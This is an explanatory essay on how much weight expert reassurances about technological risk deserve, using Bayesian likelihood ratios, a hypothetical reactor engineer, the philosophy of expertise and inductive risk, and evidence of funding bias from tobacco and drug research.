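# Expert reassurance as evidence about technological risk

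## What an expert's reassurance is

An expert's reassurance is a specialist's claim that people need not worry about a technology because it is impossible, distant, safe or containable. Governments, investors and the public have heard such claims about nuclear power, new drugs and artificial intelligence, and most people who hear them cannot check them. The people who know a technology best are often those who build it, and they may lose a lot if others come to think it is dangerous.

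Suppose an engineer works for a company that makes a new kind of nuclear reactor. A journalist asks her about accidents, and she answers, "It is safe." She has spent fifteen years on the design, she means what she says, and her salary and shares depend on the reactor's sale. Her answer is some reason to believe the reactor is safe, but how strong a reason depends above all on what she would have said if it were dangerous.

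### Testimony, stakes and experts

Philosophers call her answer testimony, meaning a statement taken as a reason to believe what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the basic puzzle: a speaker can lie, make a mistake or express herself badly, so why should a hearer who knows nothing special about her take her word? In the engineer's case, lying is probably the lesser worry. She has a stake, meaning something to gain or lose from what listeners believe, and a stake can bias a sincere person's judgement without her noticing. Money is the obvious stake, but career, reputation, loyalty to a cause and hope for the technology's benefits also count, so people who issue warnings have stakes too. A campaigner who has spent fifteen years opposing the reactor would lose standing if it proved harmless.

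Whether the engineer is an expert depends on what the word means. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) says that an expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it than the vast majority of people, fewer false ones, or both. Because most people may be badly wrong about the domain, the expert must also know a substantial number of truths about it. She also needs the skill to reach true answers to new questions. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, whether or not she is one. Listeners encounter a person's reputation before her expertise. *Expertise explained*, a 2025 article in the magazine *Think*, gives the example of patients who trust a white coat and a stethoscope because they have no time to test the doctor.

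By this definition, someone who knows every study of reactor accidents but draws largely wrong conclusions from them is not an expert in the full sense. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, which covers people who know the evidence and the opinions of leading researchers but may be wrong about the main questions. "Experts say it is safe" can therefore mean that people who know the truth say so, or only that well-read and well-regarded people do.

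Thomas Grundmann criticizes truth-linked definitions of expertise in *Experts*, a handbook chapter. He imagines a man who knows no mathematics but can get an answer from a world-famous mathematician friend whenever he asks. The man ends up with many true mathematical beliefs, but he clearly isn't a mathematician. Grundmann prefers to define an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons from it better than they do, and is competent enough as a result. A company spokesman who reassures the public by repeating what the engineering department tells him may be right as often as the engineers are, but his statement adds no evidence to theirs.

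Even a real expert may have no special authority on the question at hand. According to *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025), authority on a question depends on whether the person's belief about that question is well founded, which general expertise does not guarantee. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. The engineer might know more than anyone about her reactor's fuel but have based her view of the reactor's accident risk on a colleague's summary.

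A layperson, or novice, is anyone who lacks the relevant expertise and so cannot use her own opinions on the subject to judge the specialists. The label depends on the subject, so the engineer is a layperson about cancer and probably about some parts of her own power station.

### Four claims that sound alike

"Don't worry" can rest on any of four claims, and speakers often run them together:

- Nobody can build the technology.
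- Somebody may build it, but not for a long time.
- It will work, and serious harm is improbable.
- If something does go wrong, the harm will stay within bounds.

Evidence for one kind of reassurance is not evidence for another. Tests showing that the cooling pumps almost never fail do not show that the concrete shell would hold if they did. A forecast that the reactor is thirty years away is not evidence about how dangerous it will be when it arrives. At most, the forecast supports putting off the worry, and only if the precautions would take less than thirty years.

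The four claims are also disproved in different ways. A single working machine disproves "nobody can build it", and a machine that arrives early disproves a forecast of a distant date. The claim that harm is improbable is much harder to disprove, since a reactor with ten times the accident risk its maker states may still run for decades without an accident. The claim that harm would be contained can be properly tested only after something has gone wrong.

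Reassurances that sound alike can make different claims, so it is a mistake to add them up by their tone. An expert who says in one decade that nobody can build the reactor, and in the next that the finished reactor will not fail, has given two reassurances, the first of which proved false. When an engineer says "it is safe", she most naturally means that harm is improbable, but she could also mean that accidents will happen and the building will hold. A listener has to find out which she means before weighing her words, because the two claims require different tests and perhaps different experts.

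### The layperson's predicament

If the journalist does ask and the engineer hands over four hundred pages of analysis, the pages may not help much. John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a layperson who has not carried out the inquiry behind an expert's belief, could perhaps never become competent to do so, cannot assess the evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig argues that such a person can still rationally hold the belief if they have good reasons to think the expert has good reasons for it. But those reasons are about the expert, so learning that the engineer is careful and well trained does not strengthen the case for the reactor itself.

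Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, which many philosophers dislike. A layperson may raise an objection, but only people with the expert's training can say whether it is a good one, and she may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to her. If she judged everything for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. The public takes warnings about reactors on trust, just as it does reassurances. Hardwig himself lists the claim that nuclear power plants are not safe enough among the things he believes without having the evidence.

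Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig discusses a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues got a given number in it. A reactor is no simpler, so when the engineer says that it is safe, she is partly passing on what metallurgists, seismologists and programmers have told her. Her sincerity is evidence only about her own share of the work.

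Hardwig makes an exception that covers the engineer. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the matter, is lying, will not admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues. These concerns matter more to laypeople, who have to accept or reject an expert's reasoning largely on trust, than to other specialists, who can test a biased colleague's reasoning for themselves.

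### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In a later paper (1991), Hardwig wrote that such trust must be "at least partially blind". Goldman thinks this concedes too much. A novice may lack the expert's reasons and still have reasons to think that one expert's grounds are better than another's. Goldman considers a novice faced with two experts who disagree, here the engineer and an outside critic of the reactor, and lists five kinds of evidence she might use.

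A novice can listen to the engineer and the critic argue. Most of their premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check whether they are true, but she can still follow the exchange. If the engineer has an answer to every failure the critic describes, and the critic cannot answer the engineer's replies, that is an inconclusive sign that the engineer knows more.

Agreement from other experts can also add weight, but only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Followers who would repeat their leader's view either way add no evidence.

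Experts are also appraised by examiners, licensing bodies, and employers with a reputation to protect. Goldman treats a degree or a licence as a form of agreement, since it shows that established members of the field found the person's methods and basic beliefs sound. An engineering licence certifies this kind of general competence but doesn't assess a particular new reactor.

An expert's interests and biases are often among the easiest things for an outsider to discover. If one of two experts has a clear reason to distort the truth and the other has none, Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the second more. He cites a 1999 study of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field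 is harder to see, and it also makes agreement among the field's experts unreliable as evidence.

Goldman thinks track records are the most promising way for a novice to judge experts. He argues that a novice can sometimes check them, because a statement that is out of a layperson's reach at one time can be obvious at another. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. A mechanic whose repairs keep working earns trust in the same way.

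For reassurances, though, track records are weakest where a listener would most like to have them. The engineer's record may show that her reactors start on time and deliver the promised power. But it will probably contain few or no serious accidents, whether her estimates of accident risk are excellent or ten times too low. The psychologists Martire, Neal and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts*, distinguish "show-it" from "know-it" performances by experts, which differ in how visible, measurable and immediate they are, and suggest using the distinction to spot judgements that need more careful evaluation. The engineer can show that she can get a reactor to run, but she can only claim to know that it will not fail badly in the next forty years.

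### Do the cues solve the problem?

Goldman himself called his results "decidedly mixed", and Neil Levy (2024) thinks even that too hopeful. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy accepts that all five cues bear on who is reliable, but argues that applying them in a live dispute takes expertise. A well-prepared debater can outshine a better scientist. Scientists routinely rely on each other, so only someone who knows the field can say whether their agreement is suspiciously close or healthy. People who appraise experts need appraising too, and both sides can usually produce a distinguished name. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to the campaign of doubt about climate science. Each side accuses the other of having been bought. Even past successes are open to dispute, as when economists and epidemiologists argue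 over what the COVID lockdowns achieved.

Levy compares the novice who tries to settle such a dispute with an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement in a field that is not her own. If trespassing experts are unreliable, novices will hardly do better. He says the cues extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the people they certify, while someone who trusts other institutions will follow the same procedure just as conscientiously and reach the opposite view. Levy would instead change people's surroundings so that the signs of reliability they already respond to are harder to fake.

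The objection is strong for the disputes Levy has in mind, which are those that persist. He grants that disputes tend not to last where a track record is easy to read. His cases are therefore the ones the cues did not settle, and the cues may still work in many others. A novice who asks whether a self-described reactor designer has ever worked on a reactor is using Goldman's method, and it will rule out many false experts with little effort.

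Grundmann separates cues that count against a speaker from cues that count in favour. Signs of dishonesty, bias or vested interest are reasons not to follow someone's lead, even if that person is an expert. Their absence shows very little, since plenty of honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject. The engineer's shares are a reason to discount what she says, but owning none doesn't qualify a critic to judge reactors. Grundmann gives almost no weight to performance in debate as a favourable cue, and he finds relying on agreement among experts circular if the novice must first know who the experts are. He proposes that the novice start by trusting science as an institution that selects its members through training, open competition and criticism, and then follow the consensus among them. This works better for climate science than for the engineer. If her company's safety analysis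 is a trade secret, few of the people who could find a mistake in it have been able to examine it.

Other evidence is more hopeful. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) simulated a community that starts with no idea whom to trust. They based each agent on one of 376 Americans who had judged how probable each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was, half of them true. In every round, each agent picks a claim and consults another agent at random. If the other's answer was closer to the truth, the agent becomes slightly more likely to consult that one again; if not, it becomes more likely to rely on itself. Over many rounds, the agents came to consult the better judges more often, and this happened sooner when they pooled their experience. None of them needed to understand why the good judges were good. But agents in the model learn the true answer after every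 consultation. People who wonder about a rare reactor accident get that feedback late or never, and until they do, they cannot learn from experience whose reassurances to trust.

The philosophers Duc, Hiernaux and Sartenaer have since read Levy as a radical sceptic whose view leaves novices unable to learn anything from experts. He replies in *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) that people do gain knowledge from expert testimony, and are rational to accept it, but that this knowledge doesn't rest on Goldman's cues. Both sides are concerned with whether a novice can pick the right expert. The journalist who has the engineer's answer can start with a smaller question, which is how likely the engineer, in her job, was to say "it is safe" if the reactor was safe, and how likely if it was not. To answer that, the journalist needs to know more about companies and careers than about reactors.

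## How far a reassurance should change a belief

Suppose that before the interview the journalist thinks there is a 20% chance that the reactor is dangerous, meaning that it has a flaw that will cause a serious accident during its working life. The engineer then tells her the reactor is safe. She can use Bayes' theorem, a basic result in probability theory, to work out how far her credence in danger should fall from 0.2.

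### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance of danger means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) includes a version of the rule for odds:

new odds of danger = old odds of danger × likelihood ratio

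The likelihood ratio here is the probability of hearing the statement if the reactor is dangerous, divided by the probability of hearing it if the reactor is safe. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of danger, a ratio above 1 raises them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Goldman applies the same ratio to experts, treating the fact that an expert holds an opinion as evidence like any other.

Suppose engineers in her position call a safe reactor safe 95% of the time and a dangerous reactor safe 80% of the time, and otherwise give a warning. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so her reassurance lowers the odds of danger from 0.25 to 0.21, and the probability from 20% to about 17%. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such reactors, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. Engineers give reassurances about 160 of the dangerous ones and 760 of the safe ones, so 160 of their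 920 reassurances, or about 17%, are false.

The journalist might have learned much more from an outside inspector. Suppose he also calls 95% of safe reactors safe, but only 20% of dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, and her credence in danger falls to 5%. Both speakers are equally likely to call a safe reactor safe, so the inspector's reassurance is stronger evidence only because he is less likely to say the same of a dangerous one.

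The engineer could have an 80% chance of calling a dangerous reactor safe without lying. She might miss the flaw in half of the dangerous reactors and talk herself out of worrying about most of the flaws she noticed. An engineer who reported every flaw she found but could find only one in five would have the same figure, and her reassurance would be equally weak evidence. The inspector has to find about four flaws in five, which requires more information than the company's brochure provides.

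Nobody can look these percentages up, so a listener usually has to guess them, though measurements of how far industry ties shift published conclusions give a rough idea of the bias. Rough guesses are often good enough to tell weak evidence from stronger evidence. Statisticians commonly regard evidence that favours one side by a ratio of less than 3 as barely worth mentioning. The engineer's statement favours safety by a ratio of about 1.2, and the inspector's by nearly 5.

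Warnings work the same way. The campaigner against the reactor might warn about 95% of dangerous reactors and 80% of safe ones. Her warning should then raise the journalist's credence in danger from 20% to only 23%. If she said the reactor was safe, his credence should fall to 6%, almost as far as it would if the inspector said so.

| Speaker | Says "safe" if it is safe | Says "safe" if it is dangerous | Credence in danger after "safe" | Credence in danger after a warning |
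|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 95% | 80% | 17% | 50% |
| Inspector | 95% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Campaigner | 20% | 5% | 6% | 23% |

All these results depend on the journalist's starting probability of 20%. If she had started at 90%, the inspector's reassurance would have left her thinking the reactor was 65% likely to be dangerous. The Stanford entry gives a real example of strong evidence for something that remains improbable. Fewer than 1% of Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year. Learning that a randomly chosen American was at least 75 multiplies the odds that they died that year by about ten, but the probability is still only 8%.

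People easily confuse the strength of evidence with the probability of the conclusion. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, asks them to guard against this mistake, known in court as the prosecutor's fallacy. They should explain that findings can be much more probable under one account of events than under another even if the first account is not the more likely one, because the rest of the evidence also counts. Two people can therefore hear the same inspector's reassurance, trust him equally and still disagree about whether the reactor is safe.

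### What the other answer would have done

A warning from the engineer would raise the journalist's probability that the reactor is dangerous by 30 percentage points, from 20% to the 50% shown in the table. The engineer would warn about 20% of dangerous reactors and 5% of safe ones, so her warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into even odds. Her reassurance lowers the probability by less than 3 percentage points.

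The two possible changes in the journalist's belief balance on average. Before the interview, she can expect a reassurance with 92% probability, which would leave her at 17.4%, and a warning with 8% probability, which would leave her at 50%. Weighted by their probabilities, these results contribute 16 and 4 percentage points, which add up to the 20% she started with. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this law in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). If people expect a piece of evidence to move their belief in a particular direction on average, they should already have changed it.

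Anyone who would be alarmed by a warning from the engineer must therefore be at least a little reassured when she doesn't give one. On these numbers her reassurance is worth very little, but a reporter who would put her warning on the front page can't use her job at the company as a reason to give it no weight at all.

Yudkowsky illustrates how people break this law of probability with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on their trials in 1631. The courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches were thought to pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. A critic makes the same mistake if he would take the engineer's warning as proof of danger but takes her reassurance as proof of a cover-up. The company's supporters also make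 it if they dismiss every warning from the campaigner as meaningless but cite a quiet year from her as evidence that the reactor is safe.

If a spokesman would say "safe" whatever the facts, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the journalist's estimate at 20%. She also learns nothing from his not warning her, because he would never do so. She may learn almost as little from the silence of a gagged engineer. Before taking comfort from the absence of a warning, a listener has to ask whether one could have reached her.

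### When a reassurance is evidence of danger

A worthless reassurance gives no reason to think the reactor is dangerous. A reassurance should make people think danger is more likely only if it is more probable when the reactor is dangerous than when it is safe. This can happen if companies reassure people only when something has gone wrong.

Suppose a reactor's owner says nothing about safety in an ordinary year, but always announces that the reactor is safe after an incident such as an emergency shutdown. In any year, a dangerous reactor has a 30% chance of an incident and a safe one has a 5% chance. A local resident reads the announcement, knowing how the company behaves but not having heard of an incident. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.05, or 6, so his credence in danger should rise from 20% to 60%. In a year without an announcement, it should fall to about 16%. He isn't repeating the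 witch-hunters' mistake, because he would have treated silence as evidence of safety.

The announcement is bad news to the resident only because he learns from it that there has been an incident. The journalist already knows about the shutdown and is at 60% before the company speaks, so she shouldn't count the shutdown twice. Suppose the company is a little less willing to make the announcement about a dangerous reactor than about a safe one, in the same ratio as the engineer (80% to 95%). Then the announcement is evidence of danger for the resident, who should go from 20% to 56%, but slight evidence of safety for the journalist, who should go from 60% to 56%.

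A weak reassurance can also backfire. In *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), Harris, Corner and Hahn explain that faint praise can lower people's opinion of someone because they infer that more important evidence is missing. Someone who reads in a job reference that James is polite and punctual will suspect that he isn't much good at the job.

Suppose the journalist asks about accidents and the engineer replies only that the staff are highly trained. If 70% of safe reactors and 10% of dangerous ones have passed a demanding test of the concrete shell, and the engineer would certainly have mentioned a pass, then the omission triples the odds of danger. The journalist's credence that the reactor is dangerous rises to 43%. This inference assumes that the engineer would give the best evidence available. That is a fair assumption about a prepared press statement, but a remark on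 the way to the car park may leave out a great deal.

### Why a lower credence may not be enough

The inspector's reassurance lowers the chance of danger to 5%. Whether that is low enough to call the reactor safe depends on how bad the harm would be, which Bayes' theorem doesn't determine. Few people would worry about a 5% chance that a kettle will break. But when a colleague called a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction remote, the physicist Isidor Rabi objected that people might die of it.

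Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't leave it to others to decide how strong the evidence for a hypothesis needs to be. Their work includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses, and since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is a moral judgement. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists who built the first atomic bomb had wanted to be that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

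The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and Rudner's reasoning is now known as the argument from inductive risk. It applies to the engineer because when she says "It is safe", she has judged the remaining risk to be small enough. The journalist can't tell from those words whether she means one chance in twenty or one in a million. Her company would pay for any further safeguards, while the people living nearby would suffer much of the harm from an accident. A risk that seems acceptable at the company may therefore be too high for them, even if the engineer's estimate is unbiased. The campaigner may call the reactor dangerous at one chance in a million, so she and the engineer could agree on the probability and still give the journalist opposite answers.

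In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) drew a different conclusion from Rudner's premises, that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A vet may be confident enough to give it to a pet monkey when a doctor should not yet give it to a child. No single verdict can suit both, but if the scientist reports the probability that the vaccine is free of active virus, each can decide by considering how bad a mistake would be. By the same reasoning, the inspector should report "5%" and let the people affected decide whether that is safe.

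Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses, though he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. His answer is reasonable, because a person can be 95% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about her own confidence. But the inspector still has to decide which measurements to trust before he has a figure to report, and those decisions can be wrong too.

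Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, bases her reply to Jeffrey on decisions of this kind. She examines a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They had given rats the chemical for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of the animals' livers. A pathologist reread the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a team of seven reread them in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists disagreed among themselves, so they voted and counted four votes as a consensus.

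A pathologist who classifies every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin seem safer than it is, while one who classifies them all as malignant will make it seem more dangerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would have helped, but they could recognise the two highest doses from other damage to the liver. Any probability from the study would depend on how they classified the doubtful growths, and people using the figure wouldn't see those choices. Maine relaxed its rules on dioxin after the 1990 reading.

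The study also found no significant increase in cancer among rats given the lowest dose. This is only weak reassurance that small amounts of dioxin are harmless, because each group contained just 50 rats. If the dose gave cancer to one extra rat in every hundred, there would still be a 60% chance of seeing no extra cancers in a group of 50. Finding none is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely if the dose is harmless as if it does that much harm. If millions of people received a dose with the same effect, it would cause tens of thousands of cancers. Regulators who assumed that some dose was harmless allowed about a hundred times as much dioxin in the environment as regulators who did not, such as those in the United States.

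Douglas thinks values can properly influence a scientist's judgment when the evidence leaves room for error and the scientist has to choose which error to risk. This doesn't let scientists believe whatever suits them, since wanting dioxin to be harmless is no evidence that it is. She adds that people act on scientists' assurances of safety because scientists have authority, and that scientists share responsibility for foreseeable mistakes.

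Philosophers still disagree about whether Douglas's example refutes Jeffrey. His advice to give a probability is sound for anyone offering a reassurance, since a listener can do more with "5%" than with "safe". Douglas's example is a reason to ask for more than one number. If experts estimate the risk at 2% when they treat every doubtful case as harmless and 6% when they treat every one as harmful, a listener needs both figures. She may find that she should do the same thing either way.

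### A rule for acting

The standard way to decide is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the best total. Jeffrey illustrates this with someone at the edge of a frozen lake. Suppose she thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and she would enjoy skating as much as she would dislike getting wet. Then she should skate. If falling in would be ten times as bad as skating would be good, she should stay on the bank, even though her opinion of the ice hasn't changed.

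Under this method, a precaution that would prevent the harm is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of the harm times the loss. If the precaution would only halve the probability of harm, it must cost less than half that product.

Suppose a safeguard for the reactor costs $100 million and an accident would cost $1 billion. At a 20% chance of danger, the expected loss is $200 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. The engineer's reassurance lowers the expected loss to $174 million, so the safeguard is still worth buying. The inspector's reassurance lowers it to $50 million, which is less than the safeguard's price, so the safeguard is no longer worth buying. But if an accident would cost $10 billion, the expected loss after the inspector's reassurance is still $500 million, and the owner should buy the safeguard even though the reactor is probably safe.

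Money is a rough measure of loss. Jeffrey points out that a bet that is attractive at one dollar may be foolish at a thousand for someone of moderate means, and an accident that ruins a town is worse for the people who live there than its cost in dollars suggests. Many statisticians also doubt that anyone can justify a probability in every case. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed an alternative, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Applied directly to the reactor, this rule means buying the safeguard whenever an accident would cost more than the safeguard, however small the chance of an accident, so no reassurance short of proof could change the decision. Jeffrey considered this far too pessimistic as a general policy. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise but had no account of when.

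Where people can estimate the probabilities, they can work out how reliable a reassurance would have to be. If an accident would cost $10 billion and a safeguard costs $100 million, it makes sense to go without the safeguard only if the chance that the reactor is dangerous is below 1%. To lower the journalist's estimate of that chance from 20% to 1%, a speaker must be about 25 times as likely to call a safe reactor safe as to call a dangerous one safe. A speaker who reassures people about 95% of safe reactors must therefore do so about fewer than 4% of dangerous ones, compared with 80% for the engineer.

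## What a stake does to expert judgement

A stake can make the engineer more likely to call a dangerous reactor safe in several ways, most of which don't require her to say anything she thinks is false.

### From the stake to the statement

The crudest way for an expert to serve a stake is to lie. Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes a study of building ventilation paid for by the Center for Indoor Air Research, which tobacco companies had founded. The study concluded that a well-ventilated building could have clean air even with moderate smoking, and witnesses used it to argue against indoor smoking restrictions. A subcommittee of the US Congress later found that someone had altered and fabricated the data. Such lies are risky for the liar because a single colleague or investigator can expose them.

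A sincere person can reach the same convenient answer through motivated reasoning, which means holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard. The engineer might check a worrying test result three times and a comforting one once. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave students the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident and assigned them at random to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side. They also offered a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge would award, so bias could lose the students money. When students learned their side before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions averaged about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $6,900.

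Training does little to protect experts from bias. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* collects experiments in which experts showed much the same biases as novices. Expert programmers, for example, tended to test software on data that fitted what they already believed about it, just as beginners did. The experiment didn't test the effect of money, but the same habit would suit a builder with a stake in the result.

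Someone with a stake can also choose which questions to ask and how to answer them. At the Center for Indoor Air Research, 70% of the peer-reviewed projects were about pollutants other than tobacco smoke. The tobacco company R. J. Reynolds originated and largely controlled a study of smoke exposure in sixteen cities. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) explain in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* that the study pooled workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. This comparison was misleading even without any false measurements. They argue that a proper analysis of the data instead supports smoke-free workplaces, because these would halve the total exposure of people who live with smokers and almost eliminate it for most others.

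Companies can also keep bad results to themselves. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970, and its executives decided which of the laboratory's findings to release. The laboratory published a study that linked lung cancer to green tea but, according to Bero, did not publish evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences reports that some drug companies don't let researchers see all the data from their own trials, or publish without approval. In 2001 the editors of thirteen medical journals announced that they would reject drug studies unless the authors had full access to the data.

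Withholding results can turn good tests into poor evidence. Suppose a test misses a reactor's flaw 20% of the time, which makes it about as good as the inspector. If the company runs ten independent tests and publishes only a clean one, it will have a clean result to publish for 89% of dangerous reactors. The journalist's credence that the reactor is dangerous should then fall only from 20% to 18%. If she thinks the published test was the only one, she will lower it to 5%.

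### Who goes into the field

People who think a technology is dangerous tend not to build it, so its builders may be confident even if their jobs have never influenced their judgement. Suppose 100 newly trained engineers study the plans for a reactor and each honestly decides whether it is safe. If it is safe, 80 of them will judge it safe, and if it is dangerous, only 30 will judge it safe. The opinion of one of these engineers, picked at random, is fairly good evidence. If that engineer says the reactor is safe, the journalist should lower her estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 20% to 9%.

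Now suppose that only the engineers who think the reactor is safe go to work on it. Everyone on the project will call it safe whether or not it is, so the likelihood ratio is 1, even though nobody has lied or reasoned badly. The useful evidence is the number of engineers who stayed away, which is 20 if the reactor is safe and 70 if it is dangerous. The journalist misses this evidence because he or she meets only the engineers at the reactor.

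Real sorting is less complete, because some worried engineers will take the job for the salary or in the hope of making the reactor safer. If a quarter of the worried engineers do, a builder's reassurance lowers the journalist's credence to 14%. That is still much weaker evidence than reassurance from an engineer picked at random. The sorting may also continue after hiring, as people who become worried leave and the company chooses which of the others will speak to journalists.

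An industry can choose the experts itself. Bero quotes the notes of a 1988 meeting at which Philip Morris proposed setting up teams of scientists in key countries "to keep the controversy alive" about passive smoking. A company with that aim doesn't have to change scientists' minds if it can find a few who already agree with it.

Selection works in reverse among people who study a danger. If only the engineers who think a reactor is dangerous go on to specialize in reactor accidents, every accident specialist will warn about it whether or not it is dangerous, so their warnings will also have a likelihood ratio of 1. A specialist who decides that the hazard is imaginary would also lose her research subject and perhaps her grant. The same selection complicates comparisons between researchers who build AI systems and those who study the risks of those systems.

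Specialists may be worried because of what they have learned, so it helps a journalist to ask what they believed before they entered the field. If a person joined a reactor company with doubts and lost them while working on the design, her change of mind is some evidence in the design's favour, although her salary may also have influenced her.

### Reviews of passive smoking

The effect of a stake is easiest to measure when the truth has since become clear. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated the quality of each review, and they classified its conclusion together with one of the paper's authors. Barnes and Bero counted a reviewer as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew the reviewer had taken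 industry money or participated in industry-sponsored activities.

Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews on passive smoking, 39 of which concluded that it is harmless. According to the BMJ news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998), authors affiliated with the tobacco industry reached that conclusion in 29 of 31 reviews (94%), and other authors in 10 of 75 (13%). Affiliation was the only factor that predicted the conclusion after Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. The odds of a "harmless" conclusion were 88.4 times as high for affiliated authors (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The news report describes them as "88 times more likely" to reach it, but this confuses odds with probabilities, since 94% is only about seven times 13%.

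Passive smoking causes disease, as the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences had concluded by 1986. The "harmless" verdicts were therefore false, and their frequency in each group is how often that group reassured readers about something harmful. Nobody can observe how often the same authors would have called passive smoking harmless if it had been, but the figure can't exceed 100%. A "harmless" verdict from an affiliated author was therefore at most 31/29, or 1.07, times as probable if passive smoking was harmless as if it was harmful. For the other authors, the ratio was at most 75/10, or 7.5.

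| Authors | Reviews | Found no harm | Ceiling on the ratio favouring safety | Lowest credence in danger after one reassurance, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-affiliated | 31 | 29 | 1.07 | 19% |
| Others | 75 | 10 | 7.5 | 3% |

Trusting both groups equally would have been a large mistake, because the affiliated authors' reassurances were almost worthless as evidence, while a reassurance from an unaffiliated author could have been stronger evidence than the inspector's.

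The true ratios are probably lower than these ceilings. If the unaffiliated authors would have called a harmless exposure harmless only 60% of the time, their ratio was 4.5. Because the samples are small, chance alone could put the ceiling anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.3 for the affiliated authors and from about 4 to 15 for the others. These ranges would be wider still if the same people wrote several of the reviews. Three-quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had funded them, so some of the ten unaffiliated authors who found no harm may have had ties that Barnes and Bero missed. And a reviewer who saw no proof of harm in 1980, before the first major studies, made a smaller mistake than one who saw none in 1995.

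The figures don't show that money changed anyone's opinion, because tobacco companies may have sought out scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful. Whether funding changed opinions or followed them matters to a university deciding whether to ban tobacco funding, but much less to a reader deciding how far to trust an affiliated author, since the author's conclusion is equally uninformative either way.

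Tobacco is an extreme case, so it would be a mistake to apply 1.07 to every expert with a stake. Tobacco companies were fighting lawsuits and regulation, their lawyers helped to choose and design research, and the health effects of passive smoking were small enough to argue about. A large European study published in 1998 estimated that the spouses of smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer. Most experts who work for companies are not taking part in a campaign like the tobacco industry's.

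### Studies of drugs

Evidence from medicine suggests a smaller effect. The study of cancer drugs by Friedberg and colleagues, which Goldman cites, covered only 44 analyses of whether a drug was worth its cost. Conclusions were unfavourable in 9 of the 24 analyses funded by nonprofits and 1 of the 20 funded by drug companies. With two more unfavourable analyses from companies, chance could fairly easily have produced the gap. A company can also wait for signs that its drug will do well before paying for an analysis. Members of the team later reviewed the economic literature on six cancer drugs and found that the two groups of studies reported their work differently, which they suggested might explain part of the original gap.

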